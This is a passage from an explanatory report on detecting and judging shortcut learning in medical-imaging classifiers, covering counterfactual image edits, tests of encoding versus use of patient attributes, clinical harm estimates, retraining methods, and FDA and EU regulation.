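As the correlation disappears, the gap shrinks from 0.28–0.40 to about zero. For drains, the network trained at 75% has a gap of 0.14 but no shortfall against the balanced network. The 75% network gained from drains when they were informative, but there is no sign that it learned less about pneumothorax.

Weng and colleagues nevertheless caution that a difference in AUROC can't show which feature caused it. Selecting images by pacemaker also selects for whatever tends to accompany pacemakers. If X-rays with pacemakers usually carry a certain text marker, the network may have learned the marker instead, and the results in the table would be the same.

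### Editing the shortcut in the same image

Editing separates the pacemaker from the marker. The tester takes an X-ray, removes only the pacemaker, and runs the model on both versions. If f is the model's predicted probability, x the original and x′ the edited version, the effect for that patient is

f(x) − f(x′).

The paired effect is the average, over many patients, of the difference between the model's output with the shortcut in the image and its output without it. Each patient serves as their own control, so age, severity and scanner are the same in both images. The paired effect directly measures how much the model relies on the shortcut, and it doesn't require a diagnosis for the test images.

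Some edits need only basic image software. DeGrave and colleagues moved the collarbone region of an X-ray to the top border of the image, to imitate a difference in how the two collections positioned patients. This raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. Removing a pacemaker is harder, because the space it occupied has to be filled with something plausible.

Weng and colleagues used a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. Their method, FastDiME, works as follows:

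1. Add a moderate amount of noise to the original X-ray.
2. Remove the noise gradually, while a separate pacemaker detector steers the result towards "no pacemaker" and a penalty keeps it close to the original.
3. Partway through, compare the emerging image with the original to find the region that is changing.
4. Restore everything outside that region, and repeat until the noise is gone.

The same procedure can add a pacemaker. The researchers added the shortcut to every image in the balanced test sets that lacked it, removed it from every image that had it, and recorded how the diagnostic networks' predictions changed.

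| Suspected shortcut | Diseased training images with shortcut | Average change, ignoring direction | Fall after removal | Rise after addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker | 100% | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| | 75% | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| | 50% | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Chest drain | 100% | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| | 75% | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| | 50% | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| Ruler | 100% | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
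| | 75% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| | 50% | 0.09 | −0.04 | 0.03 |

When pacemakers and enlarged hearts were perfectly correlated in the training data, removing a pacemaker from an image lowered the predicted probability of an enlarged heart by 0.40 on average. The balanced network's predictions also changed, by about 0.12 ignoring direction, but some rose and others fell, so the average change was close to zero. These changes may be side effects of the editing. A tester should therefore report the direction of the change and compare it with a reference model, because the 0.12 alone could be mistaken for reliance on the pacemaker.

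The drain results probably understate the effect. Removing a drain lowered the prediction by only 0.04, although the same network's AUROC had fallen by 0.33 on the balanced set. In a separate check of the edits, the predicted presence of the shortcut changed by about 0.76 on average for pacemakers but only 0.22 for drains. The edits may therefore have left many drains in place, and a small paired effect can rule out a shortcut only if the edit removed it.

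AUROC on the edited images is not a substitute for the paired effect, because flipping every drain in a balanced set produces another balanced set. The AUROC was 0.65 on both sets.

### When the edit changes the disease

An editing model is also trained on medical images, so it may learn the same spurious correlation. If most of the drains in its training images appear with a pneumothorax, it may also expand the collapsed lung when it removes the drain. The predicted probability of pneumothorax would then fall even for a classifier that uses only the lung.

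*RadEdit* (2023) found the reverse problem in an earlier editor called LANCE, which sometimes removed support devices when instructed to remove disease. The paper attributes this to correlations in the diffusion model's training data. RadEdit reduces the problem with separate masks for the region to edit and the region to keep. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (Min, You and colleagues, 2026) also restricts changes to specified regions and produces a map of them. Weng and colleagues trained their pacemaker and drain detectors only on diseased patients, so that the detectors could not confuse the device with the diagnosis.

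Masks can't help much when a drain crosses the edge of the collapsed lung, because they can't separate the shortcut from the disease there. Image translation, in which a network changes whatever distinguishes one class from another, separates the two least. DeGrave and colleagues trained such networks to make COVID-negative X-rays look positive, and the classifiers usually labeled the results positive. But the translation had altered the lungs as well as the markers and borders, so the test could not show which change had affected the classifiers' predictions.

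Checking the edit with another classifier is risky. In *PRISM* (2025), a classifier kept predicting support devices after an editor had removed them, probably because devices and pleural effusion were correlated in its training data. A tester who trusted that classifier would wrongly conclude that the edit had failed.

In *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Gurram (2026) erased lesions instead of shortcuts, asked models whether the finding was still there, and had people check the edits. Nine current vision-language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, reported between 41% and 62% of the erased findings. Two trainee physicians, who did not know which images had been edited, could barely tell edited images from originals. But they also called the finding present in 54.7% of their readings of erased images, so many of the models'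 apparent errors may have been correct. For colonoscopy, however, the physicians' readings suggested that the erasure had worked, and the models still reported 45% of the erased polyps.

Gurram also made control edits, some with the same tool and shape elsewhere in the image and others in a ring just outside the lesion. For a chest drain, the equivalent would be replacing a drain-shaped strip of normal tissue. If this changes the prediction as much as removing the drain does, the model is responding to the editing. Radiologists should also compare a sample of image pairs to confirm that the drain is gone and the pneumothorax is unchanged.

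The tester can also edit the disease and leave the shortcut alone. *RoentMod* (2025) describes a tool that adds a chosen disease to a real chest X-ray. A model that has learned the disease should respond to the addition even if the image shows no device.

### Why encoding is not use

Age, sex and race aren't confined to a small region of the image that researchers could erase, so they often look for these attributes in a network's internal features instead. They freeze the network and train a simple classifier to predict the attribute from those features. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found information about age, race and sex in disease models for chest X-rays, and linked this encoding to unequal performance between groups.

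But a network can encode an attribute without using it. Its final layer typically takes a weighted sum of the internal features, and the features that reveal a patient's sex may have weights near zero or contributions that cancel. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that it was unclear how to establish whether a model uses such information.

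Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured separately how much the models' features encode each of 24 patient attributes and how much classifiers use that information. To measure use, they removed the part of six pretrained networks' features that a linear formula could predict from an attribute, retrained a simple classifier for each of ten chest findings, and recorded how far its AUROC fell.

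| Attribute | AUROC for predicting the attribute | Average fall in AUROC for the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | Under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to detect but contributed almost nothing to performance. The strength of an attribute's association with a finding in the patient data explained about half the variation in how much AUROC fell when the attribute was removed. Unequal performance between groups was a separate issue. AUROC differed by 0.069 on average between racial groups but fell by only 0.0015 when race was removed.

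The subtraction removes only linear information, so a more flexible network could still recover sex from the remaining features with an AUROC of 0.97. A nonlinear version of the test ranked five attributes in the same order, but a small fall still doesn't prove that a complex diagnostic network ignores the attribute.

### The shortcut test of Brown and colleagues

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, proposed a way to test use directly, which they call ShorT. They train many versions of a model that encode an attribute to different degrees, and check whether unfairness rises with the encoding. For age and pleural effusion in the NIH X-rays, the steps were:

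1. Train an ordinary effusion model, then freeze it and train a linear predictor of age on its internal features. The average error measures the encoding, and a smaller error means more of it. Training a whole network to predict age gave an error of 6.4 years, and guessing the average age gave 13.6. The effusion model's features gave 11.9.
2. Add a second output that predicts age, and retrain. A positive setting makes training reward the shared features for containing age, and a negative one penalises them for it. The researchers used 25 settings and five training runs of each, for 125 models.
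3. Measure each model's AUROC, age encoding and unfairness, and discard models with an AUROC below 0.8.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between age error and unfairness. If models that encode less age are consistently fairer, the correlation is negative and indicates a shortcut.

Brown and colleagues measured unfairness by separation, which is zero when neither sensitivity nor the false positive rate changes steadily with age. They fit one logistic curve to the model's decisions for diseased patients and another for healthy patients, with age as the only input, and averaged the absolute slopes. A separation of 0.01 corresponds to a change of about 10.5% in the odds of a positive call over ten years of age, since e^(0.01 × 10) ≈ 1.105.

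They ran the test on the original data and on two subsamples, one with a larger age difference between patients with and without effusion and one with almost none.

| Data | Age difference between classes | Average AUROC | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.224 | 0.016 |
| Biased | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.668 | Below 0.001 |
| Balanced | Approximately none | 0.883 | 0.116 | 0.218 |

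The test detected the shortcut when the researchers had strengthened it and did not detect one when they had removed the correlation. The biased models had the highest AUROC, so AUROC alone did not reveal the shortcut.

The same experiment is also the clearest evidence that a model can encode age without using it. Among models that encoded age about equally well, with an age error between 8.5 and 9.5 years, the average separation was 0.0016 for those trained on balanced data and 0.0384 for those trained on biased data. Over a decade of age, these separations amount to disparities of 1.6% and 47%.

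A test for enlarged hearts in CheXpert indicated a shortcut based on race. The correlation was 0.469. It is positive because the researchers measured the encoding of race by AUROC, and a higher AUROC means more encoding.

In dermatology, by contrast, Brown and colleagues conclude that shortcut learning was probably not the main cause of the gap. They studied a model that classified skin conditions from photographs, where acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. The model encoded age strongly and was much less sensitive to acne in older patients, with a separation between 0.058 and 0.076. But changing how strongly it encoded age did not significantly change the unfairness (correlation −0.177, p = 0.075). The gap may instead exist because acne looks different in older patients, because the training data contain too few of them, or because their labels or photographs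 are worse.

This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the acne correlation of −0.177 is close to the −0.224 that was taken as evidence of a shortcut for effusion, and their 95% confidence intervals (roughly −0.36 to 0.02 and −0.39 to −0.04) largely overlap. The p-value also depends on how many models the researchers train, so training more might have made the acne result significant. The stronger evidence for the conclusion is that the acne models were far less fair than the original effusion models, yet their unfairness depended no more clearly on encoding.

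ShorT tests whether a model uses a shortcut, but it doesn't measure how much harm the shortcut causes. It requires a record of each patient's attribute, enough patients of every age to measure fairness, and training settings that change how strongly the model encodes the attribute. It also compares retrained versions of a model, so a hospital can't apply it to a commercial product that it can't retrain.

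### Age and sex as legitimate evidence

A chest drain is never a sign of an untreated pneumothorax, but traits such as age and sex can affect a patient's risk of disease. Breast cancer is more common in women, and melanoma is more common in people with lighter skin. Critics can fairly object that a test set in which disease is equally common at every age doesn't match any real population, and that a model may score lower on it because it uses accurate information about risk.

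The balanced population is an experimental condition, much like random assignment in a drug trial. It separates evidence in the image from evidence from the patient's group. Suppose 10% of older patients and 2% of younger ones at a hospital have an effusion, and a certain shadow is five times as common in patients with an effusion as in those without. By Bayes' rule, seeing the shadow multiplies each group's initial odds by five, so the probability of an effusion rises to 36% for an older patient and 9% for a younger one.

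At another hospital, 5% of both groups have an effusion, so a patient with the same shadow has a 21% chance of having one, whatever their age. A model that has learned the first hospital's rates will overestimate the risk for older patients and underestimate it for younger ones. A model that uses only the shadow can be combined with local rates.

This argument may not hold when age changes what a disease looks like, because the factor of five may then differ between groups, and a model may need to recognise age to read the image correctly. Makar and colleagues' framework also assumes that age doesn't cause the disease, which may be false. If the association between age and disease is stable everywhere, ignoring it makes predictions worse without making them more reliable. Determining which of these situations applies requires medical knowledge about causes, which test scores don't provide.

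Brown and colleagues count an effect as a shortcut if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance, so they don't need to divide attributes strictly into legitimate and spurious ones. They let the user decide what counts as a considerable improvement. For effusion, making models encode age less made them slightly fairer but also less accurate, so some of the age information was probably useful. For enlarged hearts, some models were fairer with regard to race and performed as well as the original model, which makes the original's use of race hard to defend.

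Even a true association can do harm if the model gives it too much weight. A model that has learned to associate breast cancer with women may miss the disease in a man whose scan shows it plainly. Such errors would hardly lower the average score, because these patients are rare.

### What each pattern of results permits

| Pattern | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The score falls, and the reference model's score falls equally on the same images. | The images are harder or of lower quality. There is no evidence of reliance from the drop, unless the reference uses the same shortcut. |
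| The score falls, but the difference disappears among equally severe cases. | Case mix explains the drop. |
| Only the examined model's score falls, and the fall grows with the training correlation. | The shortcut, or something that accompanies it, caused the drop. |
| Only the examined model's score falls, and checked edits change its predictions in the expected direction while control edits do not. | The shortcut caused at least part of the drop. |
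| Only the examined model's score falls, but edits have no effect. | Either the edits failed or the model uses a different feature that accompanies the suspected one. |
| The score does not fall, but checked edits change the predictions. | The model relies on the shortcut. The test sets may share the correlation, the original correlation may be weak, or another shortcut may offset this one. |
| The score does not fall, and checked edits have no effect in a large sample. | Any reliance on this shortcut is small in patients like these. Other shortcuts remain possible. |
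| A classifier can recover the attribute from the model's features, with no other evidence. | The model encodes the attribute. Whether it uses it is unknown. |
| Performance differs between groups, but not in step with the encoding. | The shortcut is probably not the main cause. Look at disease appearance, labels and sample size. |
| The score falls when age or sex no longer predicts the disease, although the attribute is a real risk factor. | The model uses group risk. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the association is stable where the model will be used, and on the errors for atypical patients. |

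## Judging clinical harm and deciding on deployment

A model that clearly relies on a shortcut may do little harm in one hospital and a great deal in another. To judge the harm, a hospital has to estimate how many of its own patients the model would misclassify at the planned threshold, and what would happen to those patients.

### From sensitivity to missed patients

A hypothetical triage tool moves X-rays with a suspected pneumothorax to the front of the radiologists' queue. At its fixed threshold, its sensitivity is 0.95 for patients with a chest drain and 0.65 for those without. Its specificity is 0.60 for patients with a drain and 0.95 for those without.

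Two departments each send the model 1,000 X-rays, and 50 in each set show a pneumothorax. In intensive care, 60% of the patients with a pneumothorax already have a chest drain, as do 30% of the other 950. In the emergency department, 5% of the patients with a pneumothorax and 1% of the others have one.

| | Intensive care | Emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, with a drain | 1.5 of 30 | 0.1 of 2.5 |
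| Missed, without a drain | 7.0 of 20 | 16.6 of 47.5 |
| **All missed** | **8.5 of 50** | **16.8 of 50** |
| Overall sensitivity | 83% | 66.5% |
| False alarms | 147 of 950 | 51 of 950 |

If s is the share of pneumothorax patients with a drain, the tool misses 50 × (0.35 − 0.30s) of them. Each 10-point fall in s adds 1.5 missed patients. A balanced test set (s = 0.5) would give a sensitivity of 0.80, which is wrong for both departments. Separate sensitivities for patients with and without a drain are more useful because each department can weight them by its own value of s.

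Some of these patients would be hard for any model to diagnose. Suppose a reference model detects 80% of pneumothoraces whether or not the patient has a drain, so it misses 10 in each department. The examined tool misses about 7 more than the reference model in the emergency department. In intensive care, it misses 1.5 fewer in total but 3 more among untreated patients, who are in greater danger, so comparing total misses there would favour the wrong model.

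False alarms also do harm, and one way to account for them is net benefit, which subtracts a fraction of the false alarms from the number of useful detections. If doctors would accept nine false alarms to find one untreated pneumothorax sooner, the fraction is one ninth. Net benefit in the emergency department is then 30.9 − 50.8/9, or about 25 useful detections per 1,000 X-rays. In intensive care it is 13 − 147.25/9, or about −3, so the tool does more harm than good there, even though its sensitivity is higher than in the emergency department.

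This calculation doesn't count the benefit of finding a pneumothorax that already has a drain. That is slightly too strict, since a lung that stays collapsed may mean the drain is blocked. If those cases counted fully, the intensive care figure would also be about 25. The hospital therefore has to decide which detections would change a patient's care before it compares scores.

### Thresholds and calibration

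None of these results can be calculated from an AUROC. Suppose a model's scores are normally distributed among both healthy and diseased patients, with the same standard deviation, and the diseased average is 1.5 standard deviations higher. The AUROC is 0.86. With the threshold half a standard deviation above the healthy average, sensitivity is 84% and specificity is 69%.

Now suppose a second hospital's X-rays lack a scanner trace that the model treats as a sign of disease, so every score is one standard deviation lower. The patients stay in the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.86, but sensitivity at the old threshold drops to 50%. Predicted risks that were accurate at the first hospital are too low at the second. A doctor who orders a CT scan whenever the predicted risk exceeds 10% would order too few scans.

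The second hospital could fix this by lowering the threshold, because the error is the same for everyone. That wouldn't work if the scores were too low only for patients without drains, because a threshold low enough to catch their disease would produce even more false alarms among patients with drains. Separate thresholds for the two groups would help, but the hospital would need to know who has a drain before it could interpret the score.

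### How doctors respond to the output

A radiologist may still correctly diagnose a patient whom the model misses. In the emergency department above, the tool flags about 84 of 1,000 scans. If radiologists read all the scans with equal care and the tool changes only the order, the harm of a miss is a short delay, because an unflagged scan in a queue of 100 drops by about four places on average.

The harm is greater if doctors treat an unflagged scan as probably normal. Suppose radiologists working alone detect 90% of pneumothoraces, so they miss 5 of the 50. With the tool, they detect 97% of the cases it flags. If they still detect 90% of the unflagged cases, they miss about 2.7 in total, fewer than without the tool. If false reassurance lowers that 90% to 70%, they miss about 6, more than without the tool.

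These figures assume that radiologists find the unflagged cases no harder than the others. A small pneumothorax may be difficult for both the model and the radiologist, so the real number of misses could be higher. But shortcut errors may be easier for people to catch, since a large untreated pneumothorax can be obvious to a radiologist even when the model misses it because there is no chest drain in the image.

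In intensive care, the problem is instead that only 13 of the tool's roughly 189 alarms are for untreated pneumothoraces. Staff who learn that drains trigger most alarms may start to ignore every alarm. A hospital can measure such effects only by observing doctors who use the tool, ideally with a comparison group who don't.

### Whether a stable shortcut is acceptable

A hospital might accept a shortcut if the correlation behind it is strong and has not changed for years, because ignoring a stable risk factor makes predictions worse. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* similarly argues that where a demographic trait directly affects the disease, as sex does in breast cancer, a model's reliance on it should match the true causal effect instead of being zero. It also warns that forcing error rates to be equal can make a model worse for every group.

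One objection is that a model relying on even a stable correlation can fail the patients who need it, such as the 35% of untreated pneumothorax patients whom the triage tool misses. Another is that a doctor who adjusts the model's estimate for age counts age twice if the model has already raised that estimate because the patient looks old.

Nobody can guarantee that a correlation will last, because it may change when a hospital buys a scanner or starts treating patients earlier. Race may affect disease indirectly, for instance through socioeconomic status, and the same researchers note that such effects vary between places and over time. They leave it to the people who deploy a model to decide whether it should use demographic traits as proxies.

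The case for accepting the shortcut is weak for drains and scanners, because the doctor can already see the drain, and the make of scanner has nothing to do with the patient's lungs. Using age is easier to defend, but it would be better to enter it as a separate, visible input. The hospital could then adjust its effect to local disease rates, and doctors would know that the estimate already includes it. Whichever feature the model uses, its sensitivity must be acceptable in cases where that feature conflicts with the true diagnosis, even if its average performance is good.

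### How far retraining closes the gap

If the reference model shows that better performance is possible, the developer can try to train the model not to use the shortcut. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens compared several methods on the X-rays and retinal scans described earlier. The simplest was rebalancing, which repeats training images that have rare combinations of disease and shortcut.

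They also divided the network's final features into two parts, one to predict the disease and one to predict the shortcut, and added a penalty for statistical dependence between them. One version of the penalty used distance correlation, which is zero only when two sets of numbers are independent. The table gives AUROCs.

| Training method | Effusion, balanced | Effusion, reversed | Drusen, balanced | Drusen, reversed |
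|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Both | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

For effusion, where the shortcut was the patient's sex, nearly all the improvement came from rebalancing. It reduced the drop in score between the balanced and reversed sets from 33 points to 4, and adding distance correlation reduced it to 3. For drusen, where the shortcut was an image filter, the drop was 18 points with standard training, 6 with rebalancing alone and 1 with both methods. With rebalancing alone, the drusen network's score on the reversed set had a standard deviation of 0.09 across training runs, so the advantage of combining the methods is less certain than it looks from the averages.

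The combination did remove more information about the shortcut. A simple classifier could identify the patient's sex from the disease features with 85% accuracy after standard training, 67% after rebalancing and 54% after both, where 50% is chance. The causal tests showed that a network can encode sex without using it, so the 67% accuracy doesn't prove that the rebalanced network still relied on sex.

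Other penalties gave very different results. One that estimated mutual information scored 0.88 and 0.85 for effusion without rebalancing. Another, maximum mean discrepancy, lowered the balanced score to 0.74. A developer therefore can't assume that a method designed to remove shortcuts will work. All these methods also need a shortcut label for every training image, and rebalancing needs some conflicting cases to repeat.

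Boland and colleagues tried to avoid labelling the whole training set. They trained a "teacher" network on 20% of the data, about 580 chest X-rays with no added shortcut. They then trained a "student" on the remaining images, in which the shortcut always accompanied pneumothorax. Small classifiers attached to the internal layers of both networks predicted the disease at each layer, and training penalised the student when its predictions differed from the teacher's.

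The table compares the student with a network trained the standard way and with the reference model. The AUROCs are for the balanced test set. The sensitivity differences are between aligned and conflicting cases at a threshold of 0.5.

| Shortcut | AUROC: standard | Student | Reference | Sensitivity difference: standard | Student | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.489 | 0.689 | 0.709 | 1.000 | 0.377 | 0.131 |
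| Fixed square | 0.533 | 0.747 | 0.755 | 1.000 | 0.079 | 0.020 |
| Moving square | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.752 | 0.991 | 0.035 | 0.015 |

For the two squares, the student came close to the reference on both measures. For noise, it made up 91% of the shortfall in AUROC but removed only 72% of the excess in the sensitivity difference. At the threshold used to measure sensitivity, it would still miss about 9 more pneumothoraces among 25 patients without the noise than among 25 with it. A developer who checked only the AUROC would think the noise problem was nearly solved.

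The student also nearly matched the reference on X-rays from another hospital, with an AUROC of 0.733 after training with noise, compared with 0.737. The student needed guidance at the internal layers. When the teacher guided only the final output, the balanced AUROC for noise was 0.606 and the sensitivity difference was 0.831.

Two widely used alternatives did much worse than the student. Group DRO concentrates training on the group with the highest loss, and Just Train Twice gives more weight to images that a first network got wrong. With a fixed square and a 95% correlation, their sensitivity differences were 0.978 and 0.946, no better than the 0.912 for standard training, while the student's was 0.089. Boland and colleagues did not tune the alternatives for their data, so the comparison may be unfair to those methods.

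A hospital would find it harder than the experimenters did to know that a teacher's images are free of shortcuts. The experimenters knew the teacher's images lacked the shortcut being tested because they had added that shortcut themselves. The images presumably still included chest drains, so a teacher that relied on drains could have passed that reliance on to its student.

The medical experiment in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* used real drains as the shortcut. Every training X-ray had both a pneumothorax and a drain, or neither. The researchers kept a pretrained image network fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its output. They found the direction that represented drains in the network's features by subtracting the average for images without drains from the average for images with them. They then penalised the classifier if its prediction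 changed when the features moved along that direction.

Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with standard training and 56.0% with training on balanced groups. The various forms of the penalty closed most of that gap. In a second version, a language model picked out the network's features that looked like tubes or other spurious cues. Some classifiers that used these selections matched or exceeded the balanced one, even though nobody had told the language model which images showed drains.

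The second version still depended on drain labels in other ways. The researchers estimated its directions from 600 X-rays balanced by drain status and chose its settings by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation patients. The test set had only 25 patients per group, so the 56% accuracy has a margin of error of about 19 points. Even if the estimate is right, 56% accuracy in the worst group is far too low for clinical use. A model that matches a reference model is deployable only if the reference is itself good enough.

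### Whether corrections carry over to other hospitals

A shortcut's effects may return elsewhere even after a developer has removed them in the training hospital's data. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* tested this for age, race, sex, and the combination of sex and race. The researchers trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, using standard training and several methods for removing shortcuts or improving generalisation. They tested the networks on X-rays from five other collections.

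Unfairness here means a difference between groups in the rate of missed disease. For networks that predicted "no finding", the miss rate was the share of sick patients the network called healthy. With standard training, the miss rate for enlarged hearts differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Methods such as Group DRO could close that gap on Boston patients with little loss of AUROC.

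A network with a high AUROC in Boston usually had a high AUROC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. The correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was 0.98 for effusion and age. It was −0.50 for pneumothorax and the combination of sex and race, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair at other hospitals. The correlation was negative in 5 of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and attribute, and positive but below 0.5 in another 3.

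A gap in error rates between men and women can appear when a network is used at a new hospital. One network learned to predict "no finding" from Stanford's CheXpert X-rays, where it wrongly cleared sick men and women about equally often. On the Boston X-rays, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. The Boston images were harder for the network overall, but more so for women, which a fairness test at Stanford could not have revealed.

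A developer who has no data from the new hospital would do better to choose the network whose features contain the least demographic information than the one with the smallest gap in Boston. On average, networks chosen this way were fairer elsewhere. The best training method by this standard was adversarial training, which penalises features that reveal the patient's group. The reported p-values are as small as 10⁻¹¹⁷, but they appear to compare repeated resamples of the same 42 settings, so they greatly overstate the certainty.

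Corrections can make a model worse in other ways, even at the original hospital. When predicting "no finding", networks with more equal error rates had larger differences in calibration between groups. Some conflict between equal error rates and equal calibration is unavoidable when a disease is more common in one group. Suppose a model has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both groups. If 20% of one group has the disease, 67% of its positive results are correct. If 5% of the other group has it, only 30% are. Doctors who treat every positive result the same way will overtreat the second group.

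The researchers chose a new threshold for each dataset, so their external error rates apply to a hospital that has already adjusted the model's threshold using labelled local cases. A hospital that keeps the manufacturer's threshold might do worse. Trafton reports in *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* that lead author Haoran Zhang advises hospitals to test outside models on their own patients and to train their own models when they have enough data.

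### What regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 882 AI-enabled medical devices by May 2024, 671 of them for radiology, according to Trafton. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is a draft guidance on what manufacturers should include when they apply to market such a device. Its examples of bias include shortcuts such as a dataset in which one instrument produced all the images of diseased patients, and melanoma photographs that contain a ruler. It also warns that spurious correlations may be hard to detect when the validation data contain the same confounders as the training data.

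The draft's recommendations on data mainly concern independence and representativeness. Test data should generally come from different sites than the training data, and developers should not have access to them during development. At least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. The data should represent the intended patients in disease severity, demographics and imaging equipment, and the manufacturer should report results by subgroup. These recommendations do not include a test on data without the spurious correlation.

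A manufacturer could follow all of them and still miss a reliance on drains, because a representative sample should contain the correlation between drains and pneumothorax if the intended patients have it. The subgroup analysis could reveal the reliance if the manufacturer reported sensitivity and specificity separately for patients with and without drains. But the draft's list of patient characteristics doesn't mention treatment devices, so the manufacturer would have to think of this comparison itself.

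The recommendations are not binding, and FDA still marked the document as a draft in July 2026. An FDA agenda puts the final version on its B-list, for lower-priority guidance. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* noted in 2024 that the agency did not require external validation of clinical AI and relied on the manufacturer's own assessment.

The draft also distinguishes testing a model's performance from testing whether people can use the device safely. The second kind of test checks whether users understand the output and apply it correctly. It could reveal the false reassurance described above, but only if the test cases include patients the model misses.

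Retraining an authorised device may require a new application to FDA if a predetermined change control plan doesn't cover the change. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance on these plans, which describe future changes to a device in advance. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a manufacturer can make the changes a plan covers without a new application for each one. A manufacturer that expects to correct shortcuts later would therefore do well to include retraining and a test without the spurious correlation in the original plan.

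The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs assessment by an outside body. The Act requires training, validation and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the intended use. Providers must also look for biases that could affect health and safety. Boland and colleagues describe these duties as a mandate for rigorous testing and monitoring, but the Act does not prescribe a test without the spurious correlation. The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the high-risk duties, so they do not yet apply to medical devices.

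A hospital therefore can't take an authorisation as proof that someone has tested for a particular shortcut. It should ask the manufacturer for sensitivity and specificity by shortcut status, with the number of patients in each group. If the manufacturer doesn't have them, the hospital has to run the test itself.

### Deploy, restrict, retrain or reject

The hospital should set its performance requirements before it sees the results. For the emergency department, it might require a sensitivity of at least 80% for untreated pneumothorax at the intended threshold. It can then run the model on current patients without showing doctors the output, and compare that output with the radiologists' final diagnoses.

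| Decision | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Deploy | Performance on local conflicting cases meets the requirement even at the pessimistic end of the margin of error. Observed use shows that doctors respond safely. |
| Restrict | Performance meets the requirement in a group that staff or software can identify before the model runs, and the tool is useful for that group. |
| Retrain | A reference model meets the requirement, and the developer has enough suitable data. Fresh conflicting cases are available for a new test. |
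| Reject | Performance is clearly too low, and neither restriction nor retraining is feasible, or the tool does no better than current practice. |

Suppose the hospital tests the triage tool on 100 untreated pneumothoraces and finds a sensitivity of 65%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 74%. The tool would then clearly fail in the emergency department. If the sensitivity were 85% instead, the interval would be about 78% to 92%, and the hospital could not yet rule out a true sensitivity below the requirement. It would need about 200 cases to narrow the margin to 5 points either way, and it could continue the silent trial while collecting them.

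Restricting a model's use works best for shortcuts such as the make of scanner. If a model performs well on images from one make, the hospital can use it for those images alone. Restricting the triage tool to patients with drains would be easy but pointless, because doctors have already diagnosed and treated them. A warning that the tool is unreliable in untreated patients would not be much better, since its purpose in the emergency department is to find those patients.

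Developers need to test a retrained model on new patients, because the old test influenced the retraining. They should also repeat the causal checks, since a network that no longer uses drains may have switched to another sign of treatment, such as the bedside view.

A hospital that buys a finished product usually can't retrain it. It can ask the manufacturer to do so, change the threshold if the product allows this, or choose another tool. If the hospital has too few radiologists and patients wait hours for a diagnosis, an imperfect tool that only reorders the queue may still be better than none, provided that radiologists read every scan as carefully as before.

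### Monitoring after deployment

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* recommends continuously monitoring overall performance, performance in each group, and patient outcomes. This takes longer for rare diseases because cases accumulate slowly. If the emergency department sees about 48 untreated pneumothoraces per 1,000 X-rays, a sensitivity of 65% measured on those 48 cases has a margin of error of about 14 points. A monthly estimate based on only a few cases would mostly reflect chance.

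Monitoring the correlation can reveal a problem earlier than monitoring sensitivity. Suppose the share of pneumothorax patients in intensive care who have drains falls from 60% to 30%, perhaps because the unit starts using the tool earlier in each patient's stay. The tool's overall sensitivity would then fall from 83% to 74%, so it would miss 13 of every 50 patients instead of 8.5. Comparing 50 patients from before the change with 50 from after would usually be enough to detect the fall in drains, but probably not the fall in sensitivity. The hospital should therefore record whether the shortcut is present in every confirmed case, and track how often the tool flags scans from each department and scanner.

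The hospital also has to look for disease in scans that the tool did not flag. If radiologists take a second look only at flagged scans, many of the tool's misses will never enter the records, and its sensitivity will seem higher than it is. About 1.8% of the unflagged scans in the emergency department show a pneumothorax, so a careful second reading of 200 of them, chosen at random, should find three or four. Searching later records for patients who returned with a collapsed lung would find more missed cases, though these patients are not a random sample.

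The hospital should test the tool again after changes such as a new scanner, a software update, a revision of treatment guidelines, or the tool's use in another department, even if the monitoring figures look normal. The hospital should also agree in advance who can switch the tool off and at what level of performance, because doctors may have come to depend on it by the time a problem appears.
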